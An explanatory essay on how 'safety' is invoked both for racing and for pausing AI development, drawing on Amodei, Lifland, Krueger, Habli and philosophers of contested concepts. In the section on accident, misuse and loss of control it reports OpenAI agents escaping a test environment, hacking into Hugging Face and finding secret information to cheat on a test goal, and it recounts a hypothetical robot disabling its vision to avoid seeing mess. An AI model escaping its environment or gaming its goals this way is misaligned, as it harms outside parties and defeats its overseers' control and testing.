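# How the word safety came to justify both racing and pausing in AI debates

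## What AI safety means and the four arguments made in its name

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. The term also refers to a research field and a movement, whose members disagree about which harms count. Since about 2015, companies, researchers and governments have given safety as their reason to build advanced AI before anyone else, to slow or stop its development, to publish the finished systems, and to keep them private.

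Dario Amodei gave two of those reasons within three months. He heads Anthropic, a frontier company, meaning one that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), he asked the whole industry to slow the growth of its models' capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", giving as his first reason that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

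The two statements are consistent. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to align and safeguard their models while training continues, and he expects a coordinated version to preserve both the companies' commercial advantage and the American lead. The size of that lead therefore limits how much companies can slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A slowdown that keeps the companies in the same order benefits the leader, even if Amodei is sincere.

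### The four arguments

Two of the arguments concern weights. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. A company can let anyone download the weights (open weights) or keep them private and offer the model as a service or to chosen users (closed weights).

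- Lead: Someone will build advanced AI whatever one company or country decides, and a careless or hostile builder who got there first could do irreparable harm. So careful developers should get there first.
- Pause: Making AI safe takes time, and at the present speed companies will build systems capable of catastrophe before anyone knows how to control them. So they should stop, for a fixed time or until they meet set conditions.
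- Close the weights: Anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards and turn it to crime or war, and nobody can recall the copies. So developers should keep the weights of dangerous models to themselves.
- Open the weights: Outsiders find faults and build defences better when they can examine the model itself, and secrecy leaves a powerful technology in a few companies' hands. So developers should publish the weights.

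Many people want to lead in AI for reasons unrelated to safety. Asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026). People who want to lead for the sake of safety are less comfortable with their position. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) quotes Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic, on colleagues who feel trapped because "less conscientious people take their place" if their companies stop, but they may take part in enormous harm themselves if they continue.

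The leading and pausing camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks fail and China seems set on racing regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible "without losing to China", which makes the racing argument his fallback. He and Amodei differ largely over how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years, far more than the American lead over China, so he gives priority to an international deal. Handing the safety research to AI systems would shorten the wait but not eliminate it. *On restraining AI development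 for the sake of safety* (2026) argues that even if AIs do most of the work, it still matters how much time they have.

The arguments about weights also share a premise. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) count a model's weights among the assets that defenders must protect from theft, and observe that transparency can help people debug a system but also reveal its weak points to an attacker. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about whether the help with debugging or the risk of attack matters more.

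### Accident, misuse and loss of control

Engineers usually sort harm by intent. Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, calls unintended harm a safety accident or incident and malicious harm a security event. Lin and colleagues use an example to show why the two need different tools. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, so that Bob can tell if noise has garbled the message. The checksum does not protect against an adversary, who can change the message and compute a new one. For that, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

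An AI accident is harm that nobody wanted, as when a driverless car misreads a road sign. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system's help, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. If safety and security were divided strictly by intent, stopping misuse would belong to security, but Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as part of safety. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer or stop a system that is pursuing something they did not intend.

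Real events do not always fit these headings. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. According to ABC News, OpenAI said the system had gone to "extreme lengths" for a narrow testing goal and had found secret information it could use to cheat. This was an accident by the intent test, but to Hugging Face it was a break-in. Amodei took it as a warning of what a more capable swarm of agents could do, while some researchers objected to the word "rogue" because the system was working on a goal that humans had set.

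Some harms fit none of the three headings. Amodei lists serious economic disruption alongside misuse and loss of control. Mass unemployment could come from systems that work as designed for customers who break no law.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It bears most directly on loss of control, but people often treat it as the whole of safety. David Krueger, a researcher who helped set up the British government's AI safety institute, thinks this confusion is dangerous. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger (2026) distinguishes making a system aligned from being able to tell that it is, and suspects that the second may be much harder. Alignment also leaves open whose intentions the system follows, since a model can be aligned with a company or with a group planning a coup.

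### The engineering definition and its three open places

Habli, who works on safety-critical systems at the University of York, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Risk here means the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose one system has a one-in-ten chance of injuring one person, and another has a one-in-ten-million chance of injuring a million people. The expected number of injuries is 0.1 in both cases. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether to treat two such risks alike, which this calculation doesn't settle.

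The numbers to multiply are often missing as well. An engineer assessing a sign-reading system can name a hazard, such as misreading "slow down" in fog, and estimate how often it leads to a crash. But Habli notes that developers of general-purpose models often avoid specifying a purpose, and that the businesses deploying these models usually cannot inspect them or their training data. Even with good numbers, the definition would leave three things open.

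The harms that safety engineers try to prevent were at first physical injuries, then came to include property damage and, more recently, psychological and environmental damage. Discussions of AI have added discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) identify rival conceptions of the field. The broadest includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including harm from biased hiring software. The "Catastrophic Conception" limits AI safety wholly or mainly to preventing large-scale disasters from future systems, and the "Engineering Conception" limits it to work that uses safety engineers' methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broadest conception, partly because the boundaries of a field affect which experts policymakers hear. They also concede that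 questions about power and legitimacy, and about justice for people whom a system has already harmed, do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. So even under the broadest definition, a critic who thinks no private company should hold this much power has to recast the objection as one about harm before it counts as a safety concern.

Whether a harm is acceptable depends on what it is compared with. Habli's phrase for this is "given what else". A surgeon's incision is a physical harm, and patients accept it because of what it is for. For a medical AI, the obvious comparison is the past performance of doctors, though Habli warns that even this can mislead when the situation is new. For advanced AI, most of the argument depends on the choice of comparison. Amodei compares the risk of building it with a world in which authoritarian states build it instead and diseases stay uncured;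 his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Lifland compares the same risk with a negotiated slowdown, so the two could agree on every hazard and still disagree about whether to go on.

Habli holds that acceptability is a social question and that the people affected, or representatives they trust, should take part in the decision. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel reported. His complaint is partly about the size of the risk and partly about who chose to take it, and better engineering would not resolve the second part. Calling for participation also leaves open whether regulators, voters or people in countries that train no frontier models should have the final say.

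Habli is not neutral between the camps. His paper ends by condemning both those who play down present dangers and an "unhealthy fixation on existential threats". Still, someone who fears extinction can adopt his definition word for word.

### How the name arose

The subject was first called Friendly AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked whether a human-level or greater artificial mind would be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", and called the benevolent kind "Friendly". The opposite of "safe" here was "uncaring", so the word described the machine's motives. An introductory article of the same year, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humanity. This requires more than the engineers' definition does, since a machine that sat idle would meet Habli's definition but not this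 one.

The best-known insider's account of what came next is *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* (Krueger, 2026). Krueger says the term "AI safety" came into use around 2015 as an effort to legitimise worry about human extinction by broadening it to include problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), whose first author, Dario Amodei, was then at Google.

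The 2016 paper supports part of this. It deals with accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design, and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quicker route, or switch off its own vision because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. It cannot ask the staff about every object, so it might throw out something that belongs to them. It could also experiment with a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or carry habits from the office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous. None of these examples involves human extinction. Amodei and colleagues also remark that public discussions often call this kind of work "AI safety", which suggests that the name was in use by mid-2016 and fits Krueger's date.

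The motive of gaining respectability is harder to confirm. Amodei and colleagues say they set superintelligence aside because such scenarios can lead to speculative discussion that lacks precision. They list the people who study those scenarios separately, as the "futurist community", and hope their own work will help with both short-term and long-term risks. They do not mention respectability, but they would hardly do so if it were their aim, so the omission proves little. Krueger offers the motive as his own view of events he lived through.

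The paper also complicates his account because it extended "safety" to everyday mishaps but excluded privacy, security, fairness and economics, which it treated as worthy subjects of a different kind. Amodei himself has since added misuse and economic disruption to his list of risks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared three of the paper's categories with real cases to find what a scheme that sorts failures by stage of technical design does not adequately address.

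The engineering strand may also be older than 2015. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite a 2013 work by Yampolskiy and Fox among those that link AI safety to safety engineering. They also say that the catastrophic reading is as old as the phrase itself, though the statement they quote in support is undated. Krueger is still broadly right that people worried about catastrophe took up the term and that it then spread to cover much else.

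Many of those people later switched to the word "alignment". According to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this community writes, "alignment" began replacing "friendly AI" around 2015. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI safety" had until recently been the usual name for technical work on existential risk, and that "AI alignment" had overtaken it because it was more specific. The meaning of "alignment" then broadened too. GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, could translate a list of fruit into French if a user cleverly set up a pattern for it to continue, but it did not follow plain instructions. Alignment techniques turned such models into products, and researchers with no interest in extinction risk began using "alignment" to mean getting a model to follow instructions. Krueger recalls that one recently told him,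 "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and he thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A history like this one, which rests on a few texts and one participant's memory, can date a change in usage fairly well but explain it only tentatively. It is harder to tell whether sharing a word keeps the disputants inside one frame, a set of common assumptions about what the problem is, who may solve it and which answers count. Company statements, open letters, release announcements and government papers show which reasons people gave in public, and when. They are poor evidence of motive, since a firm that profits from leading would publish much the same sentences whether it believed them or not. By counting words across thousands of documents, researchers can learn how common a usage is and who shares it, but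 not whether two writers mean different things by "safe". Polls record how people respond to a particular wording. To learn the effect of the word itself, researchers have to run an experiment that gives randomly chosen readers texts that differ only in that word. Even then, the result describes the effect of reading a short passage once, rather than the effect of ten years of argument.

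## How one word can support opposite conclusions

Two people who draw opposite conclusions from the word "safe" may mean different things by it. They may also mean the same thing but disagree about which actions count as safe. Or they may agree on both and disagree about the facts, such as what a rival would do if a company stopped. Historians and philosophers wrote about such cases long before frontier AI companies existed, using examples such as thrift, culture, hunger and torture. Their explanations conflict in places, and company statements, open letters and polls can help decide between them.

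### Words that describe and approve at once

Quentin Skinner, a British historian of political thought, called words that both describe and judge something "evaluative-descriptive terms". "Courageous" and "cruel" are examples, and so is "safe", since calling a bridge unsafe also criticizes it. Such words are useful to people whose conduct looks suspect. *Rhetoric and Conceptual Change* (Skinner, 1999) describes a speaker who keeps a word's ordinary meaning but tries to persuade an audience that it applies to the conduct in question, despite appearances. Listeners who accept this change their moral judgment of the conduct.

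Roman lawyers learned this as a courtroom technique. Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in the first century, advised an advocate who could not deny the facts to restate them with a different motive, for example by presenting a spendthrift client as generous. He thought this was always possible because many vices are close to virtues. He also insisted that the advocate was not treating extravagance and generosity as synonyms. Everyone in court knows the difference, and the two sides disagree about which of them the client showed.

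Machiavelli used the technique against the Florentines, who had refused to punish the leaders of an uprising at Pistoia and congratulated themselves on avoiding cruelty. He agreed that cruelty was a vice, but said they had been over-indulgent. People who make the racing argument similarly agree that recklessness is bad, but say it is reckless to stand still while a worse builder gets ahead. Advocates of a pause use the same technique against the companies in the race, describing their leadership as a gamble.

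Skinner takes an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking: one generation may regard as child abuse what the previous one regarded as wholesome discipline, although parents have done nothing different. Skinner argues that if the two generations are really arguing, they must share the same concept of abuse and disagree about when it applies. By the same reasoning, racers and pausers should give similar definitions of safety but disagree about which cases count as safe.

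As Bourke (2020) explains in *Max Weber and Anglophone Historiography*, Quentin Skinner had argued since 1974 that a principle can make a difference even when someone cites it in bad faith, because the need to justify an action affects how the person carries it out. Edling and Mörkenstam (1995), in *Quentin Skinner*, quote his later formulation that part of the problem is "tailoring his projects in order to fit the available normative language". Skinner's *Moral principles and social change* (2002) begins with the opposing view of Lewis Namier, a historian of eighteenth-century British politics, who thought that the principles politicians profess are cant and have no effect on what they do.

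By this argument, a frontier company that cites safety as its reason to lead has to do some things it would otherwise have skipped, such as publishing test results or holding back a release, whatever its executives privately believe. If Namier was right, the company would behave the same way without citing safety.

Bourke thinks Skinner gives too much attention to hypocrites. Skinner's best-known example comes from the sociologist Max Weber's work on Protestant businessmen and the rise of capitalism. Skinner presents these men as tacticians who redescribed money-making to make it look pious. Bourke objects that they were sincere. They took hard work and growing profits as signs of salvation, and this belief helped shape what they saw as their interests. Similarly, an AI executive may sincerely believe that careful people should build the technology first, and that belief may be the reason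 for the company's commercial plan rather than a way to justify it. An observer looking only for bad faith would overlook this executive, whose company might do as much damage as a hypocrite's.

Skinner also changed his mind about whether anyone can misuse such a word. In the early 1970s he assumed that every evaluative term had a standard use at a given time, so an innovator who departed from it was, in a sense, tricking people. He later concluded that people can always apply these terms in conflicting ways and that every attempt to lay down the correct use is itself ideological. On that view, a critic who accuses a company of abusing the word "safety" is taking a side in the ideological argument, and so is an engineer who insists on the textbook definition. This seems too strong for a word that has technical standards. An engineer who certifies a car's brakes under a safety standard they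 do not meet has said something false, whatever her moral views. But there is no comparable standard for whether it is safe to train a more capable model next year, and Skinner's later view is much more plausible there.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson described a manoeuvre in which a word's meaning itself changes but the word keeps its power to praise. Stevenson (1938), in *Persuasive Definitions*, imagines a community that at first called people cultured if they were widely read and familiar with the arts. People admired this, so "culture" became a word of praise. Then someone who cares more about imagination announces that the true meaning of culture is imaginative sensitivity, and the admiration now goes to different people. *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* retells a version in which two speakers discuss a friend. One cites the friend's poor education, plain conversation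 and lack of subtlety as proof that he has no culture. The other can accept all of this and still call him cultured in the "true" sense.

Macagno and Walton compare this with the reverse technique, which Stevenson called quasi-definition. The speaker keeps the word's descriptive meaning but changes the feeling attached to it. For example, someone might accept that AI safety means preventing harm but use the term to suggest timidity.

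Skinner would therefore expect people who quarrel about safety to share a definition of the word, while Stevenson would expect their definitions to differ. The words "true" and "real" are often a sign that someone is offering their own definition. Aldous Huxley mocked the habit through a character who observes that any die-hard will explain that conservatism is true socialism. A writer who says that real safety lies in openness, or in American leadership, may be redefining safety in this way or may be predicting what will prevent harm. To tell which, a reader has to check whether the writer goes on to offer evidence.

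### Words that no party will give up

The British philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that an argument over a word need not end once everyone has defined their terms. He imagined a championship that goes to the team that plays the game best, regardless of how many games it wins. Each team has its own style, which its loyal supporters sincerely think is the best way to play. The supporters will never agree on who the champions are, yet they aren't confused. Gallie thought that arguments about art, democracy, social justice and the Christian tradition are like this.

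He set seven conditions for such a concept. Four of them are that it must express approval of an achievement, the achievement must have several parts, people must be able to weigh those parts differently, and its meaning must be open to revision as circumstances change. Safety easily meets these four. An engineer has to weigh likelihood against severity and one kind of harm against another, and new technology keeps changing the list of harms. A fifth condition is that each party must recognise that others contest its use of the word, and must use the word both to attack them and to defend itself.

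Gallie added the remaining two conditions to separate worthwhile contests from confusion. All the parties must trace their use of the term to an original example whose authority they accept, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or improve on what that example achieved. AI safety fits these conditions badly. Safety engineers look back to reactors, railways and aircraft, while many people who fear losing control of AI look back to the "Friendly AI" writings of 2001, which were about a machine's motives. If the two groups have no common example, Gallie's theory allows that they may be discussing different subjects under the same name.

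Gallie's players choose to keep competing, but the German historian Reinhart Koselleck was interested in words that people cannot avoid. He edited *Geschichtliche Grundbegriffe*, a dictionary of the basic concepts of German political and social life, with Otto Brunner and Werner Conze. It began to appear in 1972. For Koselleck, a concept is basic when people can't discuss the urgent questions of their time without it. Every party therefore tries to claim the word, and a party that dislikes how its opponents use "the state" or "revolution" can't just stop using the term. Skinner says that he and Koselleck both treat such concepts as "tools and weapons of debate". He attributes the difference between their projects to pace, because Koselleck follows slow changes over generations while Skinner studies the moment when somebody tries out a new application.

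Conze wrote the dictionary's entry on *Sicherheit*, the German word for both safety and security. He traced it from the Latin *securitas*, which meant freedom from care, through the protection that early modern states promised their subjects, to the social security of the twentieth century. Germans used the word to justify conflicting programmes, none of which could have openly opposed security. Territorial rulers cited their subjects' security when they regulated trade, worship and dress. In 1792, Wilhelm von Humboldt cited security to argue for a much smaller state that would protect its citizens from attack and leave their welfare to them.

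The AI debate is clearly similar, but "AI safety" may not be a basic concept in Koselleck's sense. It has been in common use for about a decade, while the word Conze studied took centuries to acquire its range of meanings. People can also argue about AI in terms of jobs, competition, rights or national security. If a government or a large company can replace "safety" with one of these and keep its audience, the word is useful to it but not indispensable.

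The sociologists Patrick Mooney and Scott Hunt came closest to this question in *Food Security* (2009), a study of American arguments about food. They called food security a consensus frame, a goal that nearly everyone endorses but that groups use to support incompatible claims. They found three such claims: that people should have enough to eat, that a community needs its own food economy to be healthy, and that the industrial food supply is vulnerable to accidents and deliberate attack.

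Mooney and Hunt then said that speakers could make each claim in a flat key, which supports the dominant institutions, or in a sharp key, which challenges them. For example, two speakers who fear that someone will poison the food supply may both want food security. The one using a flat key would argue for more inspectors and better guards at the plants, while the one using a sharp key would argue for breaking up a system in which one contaminated plant can make people ill across a continent.

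Critics who use a consensus frame get a hearing because they visibly share a goal that everybody supports, but this also makes them easy to absorb. An official can agree with the goal, borrow some of their vocabulary and offer a larger aid budget, and a critic who rejects the offer then looks unreasonable. Some critics prefer to leave the frame. In 1996 La Via Campesina, an international peasant movement, began to campaign for "food sovereignty", a term that makes it hard to avoid asking who controls the land and the seed. Someone who objects to private companies deciding humanity's future is in a similar position when officials keep responding with better testing.

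### When the dispute is about the word itself

*Verbal Disputes* (2011), by the philosopher David Chalmers, proposes a way to tell whether a dispute is only about words. It illustrates the problem with a story from William James. A squirrel clings to a tree trunk, and a man walks round the tree while the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. James's companions argued with some heat about whether the man goes round the squirrel.

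Chalmers's method of elimination is to ban the disputed expression and ask both sides to restate their views without it. If they still disagree about something that was part of the original dispute, the dispute was about more than words; otherwise it was verbal. In the squirrel's case, the banned expression is "go round". Without it, both sides agree that the man passes to the north of the squirrel, then to the east, the south and the west, and that he never gets from its belly to its side and its back. No disagreement is left, so their dispute was verbal.

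Chalmers acknowledged a limit to this method. Some words may be so basic that no simpler ones are available for restating a disagreement, and he thought the moral "ought" might be one of them. The usual definition of safety contains the word "unacceptable", so people who can't use "safe" will argue about which risks are acceptable. If they can't use "acceptable" either, they will argue about which risks anyone ought to be allowed to impose, and there may be no simpler words for that. In that case, they would have reached a substantive moral disagreement and could stop looking for a better definition.

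In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued that two people can disagree even when they mean different things by the same word. Suppose one person counts as torture any deliberate infliction of severe pain to get information, and another counts only pain of the kind that accompanies organ failure or death. They argue over whether waterboarding is torture. Each says something true in his own sense of the word, which is usually taken to show that they are talking past each other. Plunkett and Sundell reply that the two still disagree about how people should use the word "torture", and they call such an exchange a metalinguistic negotiation. The dispute matters because people attach legal and moral consequences to the word, so whoever wins largely decides what interrogators may do.

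Chalmers can accept this, because his test also finds a real dispute. If the word "torture" is banned, the two can still disagree over which acts the law should forbid. Plunkett and Sundell add a reason to look at what depends on a label. Money, jobs and invitations to advise governments depend on whether people count something as AI safety, so a dispute that sounds like hair-splitting may be about those.

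### Whether the word has simply widened

A simpler explanation is that "safety" now covers so many harms that anyone can find one to support their conclusion. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) makes the fullest case that the word's meaning has broadened. It takes the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued in 2016 that people gradually apply concepts of harm to more things. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for children's aggression that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. The word later came to cover milder cases, such as single or unintended acts and acts against equals, which Haslam calls vertical creep. It also came to cover new kinds of case, such as shunning, online abuse and adults' behaviour at work, which he calls horizontal creep. Haslam and colleagues later extended the theory to positive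 words connected with harm, including "safety".

Fearnley and Habli measure the change from safety engineers' traditional list of harms, which included trauma but not low mood. They find vertical creep in proposals to include users' emotional wellbeing in safety tests for chatbots. They find horizontal creep towards injustice built into institutions. For example, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked in 2023 for an "expansive" definition of safety that would include discriminatory hiring software, the erosion of democracy and poor working conditions in the AI supply chain. They also find horizontal creep towards human extinction and the permanent loss of human control.

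Fearnley and Habli also offer a plausible cause for the widening of the word's meaning. Older nuclear plants were closed systems, and their engineers could list most of what might go wrong. A chatbot talks to millions of people about anything they like, so it can do kinds of harm that reactor designers had no reason to consider. On this view, much of the widening is a sensible response to new machines, though Fearnley and Habli allow that people also broaden concepts for political ends.

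Fearnley and Habli are more convincing on milder harms than on extinction, where their argument faces two objections. First, death has always been the central concern of safety engineers, and the death of everyone looks like the same harm on a vastly larger scale. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value, which is fair but covers only part of what people fear. Second, their argument starts from safety engineering. If Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right about how old the catastrophic reading is, someone who starts instead from the community that popularised the phrase "AI safety" will find that concern about extinction came first and concern about fairness came later.

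Fearnley and Habli also rely on quotations, most of them from 2020 or later, which they compare with an engineering baseline. They say in a footnote that they are partly comparing general safety with AI safety, as well as earlier usage with later usage. The contrast would look much the same if the two professions had always used the word differently. To show creep over time, someone would have to count which harms writers on AI discussed as safety issues in, say, 2016 and 2026.

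Even if the meaning of "safety" has widened, that can't explain the split between racing and pausing, because the two camps often fear the same harm. Amodei and Lifland both worry about losing control of advanced AI. If everyone agreed to use "safety" only for that danger, the two would still disagree about how long the safety work will take, and so about whether to pause.

The broader meaning of "safety" better explains the dispute over model weights. Both sides can call their reasons safety reasons only if the word covers concentrated power as well as attacks. The explanation is still partial, because some people who disagree are considering the same danger, such as cyberattack.

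Creep may also explain who takes part in the argument. The more harms a word covers, the more people have a reason to use it, and the easier it becomes for governments, engineers, civil-rights researchers and people worried about extinction to sign one declaration. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's institute for AI ethics, complained that the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the American agency for workplace safety to also prevent discrimination and retrain laid-off workers. Others resent the inclusion of extinction, and Fearnley and Habli report that some researchers on safe and responsible AI do not want to be associated with the movements that promote it. A consensus frame attracts this kind of mixed group, so creep and Mooney and Hunt's account may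 describe two stages of one process.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the widening is good or bad overall. They hope that a broad word will force developers to specify which harms they mean, particularly in a safety case, the structured argument that the British nuclear industry has long had to make to show that a plant is acceptably safe. But a broad word also lets companies leave the harms unspecified, and Fearnley and Habli cite work on "safetywashing", in which developers pass off improvements in a model's general abilities as progress on safety. Which happens more often probably depends on whether anyone with authority asks for the details.

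### The case for keeping the word broad

Harding and Kirk-Giannini take a side. They use conceptual engineering, the branch of philosophy concerned with which concepts people should have, and judge each candidate concept of "AI safety" by whether it explains why the standard research topics belong to one field and whether it helps reduce harm. They also distinguish the concept people think they are using from the one that governs what they do. Many researchers, if asked, would agree that AI safety means preventing harm from AI, yet they treat work on bias or privacy as someone else's job.

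For the first purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini point to common causes. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text, so a boundary between social and catastrophic harm would separate two effects of one cause. For the second, they compare three imaginary research communities. One chooses projects purely by how much harm each is likely to prevent. The other two restrict the choice, one according to the catastrophic definition and the other according to the engineering definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the unrestricted community will prevent the most harm. They respond to the worry that it would neglect catastrophe by saying that work on catastrophic risks would lose only its automatic priority and could still be chosen on merit, although they suspect that it often would not be.

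The comparison assumes that funders always pick the best project, in which case a full list is at least as good as a shortened one. Real funders have to guess, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. Funders with a broad remit might therefore drift towards what they can measure, and a narrow remit could protect research on dangers that have not yet produced any data. Whether that protection justifies excluding other projects depends on how likely the dangers are, which the camps already disagree about.

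The proposal also doesn't settle the dispute between racing and pausing. Because Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the field by its aim, campaigners for a pause can count their policy research as AI safety, and a frontier company that argues for racing can count much of its research programme too. To challenge the company's argument, someone would have to show that its plan is likely to fail or that it does not really have that aim, and a definition can't establish either.

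### What each explanation leads one to expect

Several of these explanations could be true together, since people may redescribe a practice using a word whose meaning is also widening. But Skinner and Stevenson disagree about whether the opposed camps share a definition, and Skinner and Namier disagree about whether the word affects how people act. The table lists what we would expect to see in the AI case if each explanation were true, and what kind of finding would count against it.

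| Explanation | What to expect if it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Redescription (Skinner) | Racers and pausers define safety in similar ways and disagree about which actions are safe | Their definitions differ consistently from camp to camp |
| Constraint on the speaker (Edling and Mörkenstam, quoting Skinner) | Companies that claim the word alter some of their conduct to fit it | They behave just like rivals that never use it, as Namier would expect |
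| Persuasive definition (Stevenson) | Writers announce what "real" safety is, and the public's approval moves to the new object | Readers like a policy no better when it has the label |
| Essential contest (Gallie) | The camps recognise one another's use of the word, and their arguments improve over the years | They ignore one another, or one definition wins |
| Basic concept (Koselleck) | No influential party gives the word up, including those who dislike it | A government or large company drops it and keeps its audience |
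| Consensus frame (Mooney and Hunt) | Almost everyone endorses safety, and critics of the companies' power get small concessions or adopt another word | Large groups reject the goal, or critics use it to win structural change |
| Concept creep (Fearnley and Habli) | Writers on AI safety discuss more kinds of harm, and milder ones, as the years pass | Counts show no widening, or official bodies narrow the term |
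| Negotiation over the word (Plunkett and Sundell) | People fight hardest over the label where money, law or influence depends on it | They fight just as hard where nothing depends on it |

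## Company documents: safety as a reason to lead

People who feared advanced AI founded OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, three companies that set out to build it. They justified this with the racing argument, which has four premises:

1. Someone will build advanced AI, whatever any one developer decides.
2. How dangerous it is depends on who builds it and how carefully.
3. A developer at the front has influence that others lack.
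4. One more developer does not speed up the race so much that the added danger cancels the benefit.

If professed principles influence conduct, as Skinner argued and Namier denied, these companies should sometimes have given something up for safety. Most of the evidence on whether they did concerns the fourth premise, which the founders have written about least.

### A worked example

Suppose a careless company building advanced AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A careful company, whose chance would be 10%, then enters the field and has a 50% chance of winning. The total risk is now half of 30% plus half of 10%, or 20%, which is a third lower than before.

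But competition may raise both companies' risks. The careless company may shorten its testing once it has a rival, and the careful one may feel it has to do the same. If this adds five points to each company's risk, the total is 25% and entry still helps. If it adds ten, the total is back to 30%, and any further increase leaves the world worse off than if the careful company had stayed out.

The less likely the newcomer is to win, the less added risk from speeding up it takes to cancel the benefit of its entering the race. If it wins only a quarter of the time, the total risk starts at 25%, and five more points cancel the benefit. A careful company therefore has a reason to aim for first place, but that usually requires moving faster, which adds to the risk. It could also reduce the risk without winning if rivals copied its precautions. If that lowered the careless company's risk to 20%,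 the total would be 15%.

These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. The 30% also applies only if nobody can stop or restrain the careless company. If a law could bring its risk below 20%, the careful company might do more good by staying out and campaigning for the law.

### The claim that someone will build it

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he thought, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a lab in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

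Private emails are better evidence of motive than press releases, but these emails are also slanted. Altman was seeking Musk's support when he wrote, and each side in the lawsuit had reasons to release the messages that helped its case.

By 2023 Altman was making a stronger claim. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that it was not "possible or desirable" for society to forever stop the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The word "desirable" changes the argument, because someone who builds AI only because a halt is impossible should welcome any sign that a halt could work. A developer who also thinks a halt undesirable would keep building even then, for the benefits. Altman did think the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to temporarily limit the growth of the computing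 power they use for new models.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that powerful AI was probably coming soon, because the computing power used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year and larger models were predictably more capable. Anthropic said it might prefer a transition that took centuries, but had to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". Its founders had helped to create this trend. Several of them had worked out the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, and the same team had then led the effort to train GPT-3.

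### Who the builder is and how careful

OpenAI's founders feared that Google might build AI carelessly, but also that it might succeed and use that success to dominate, which better engineering would not prevent. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that, according to his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, Musk worried that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

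Altman still expressed the second fear ten years later. In a blog post quoted by Euronews (2026), he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things" and said the answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring.

The founders' first public answer to both fears was a nonprofit. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said that once human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution able to put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". It also wanted AI to be as widely distributed as possible. The news agency AFP, in *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015), quoted the sentence about distribution with "safely" at the end, a word missing from the version now on OpenAI's website.

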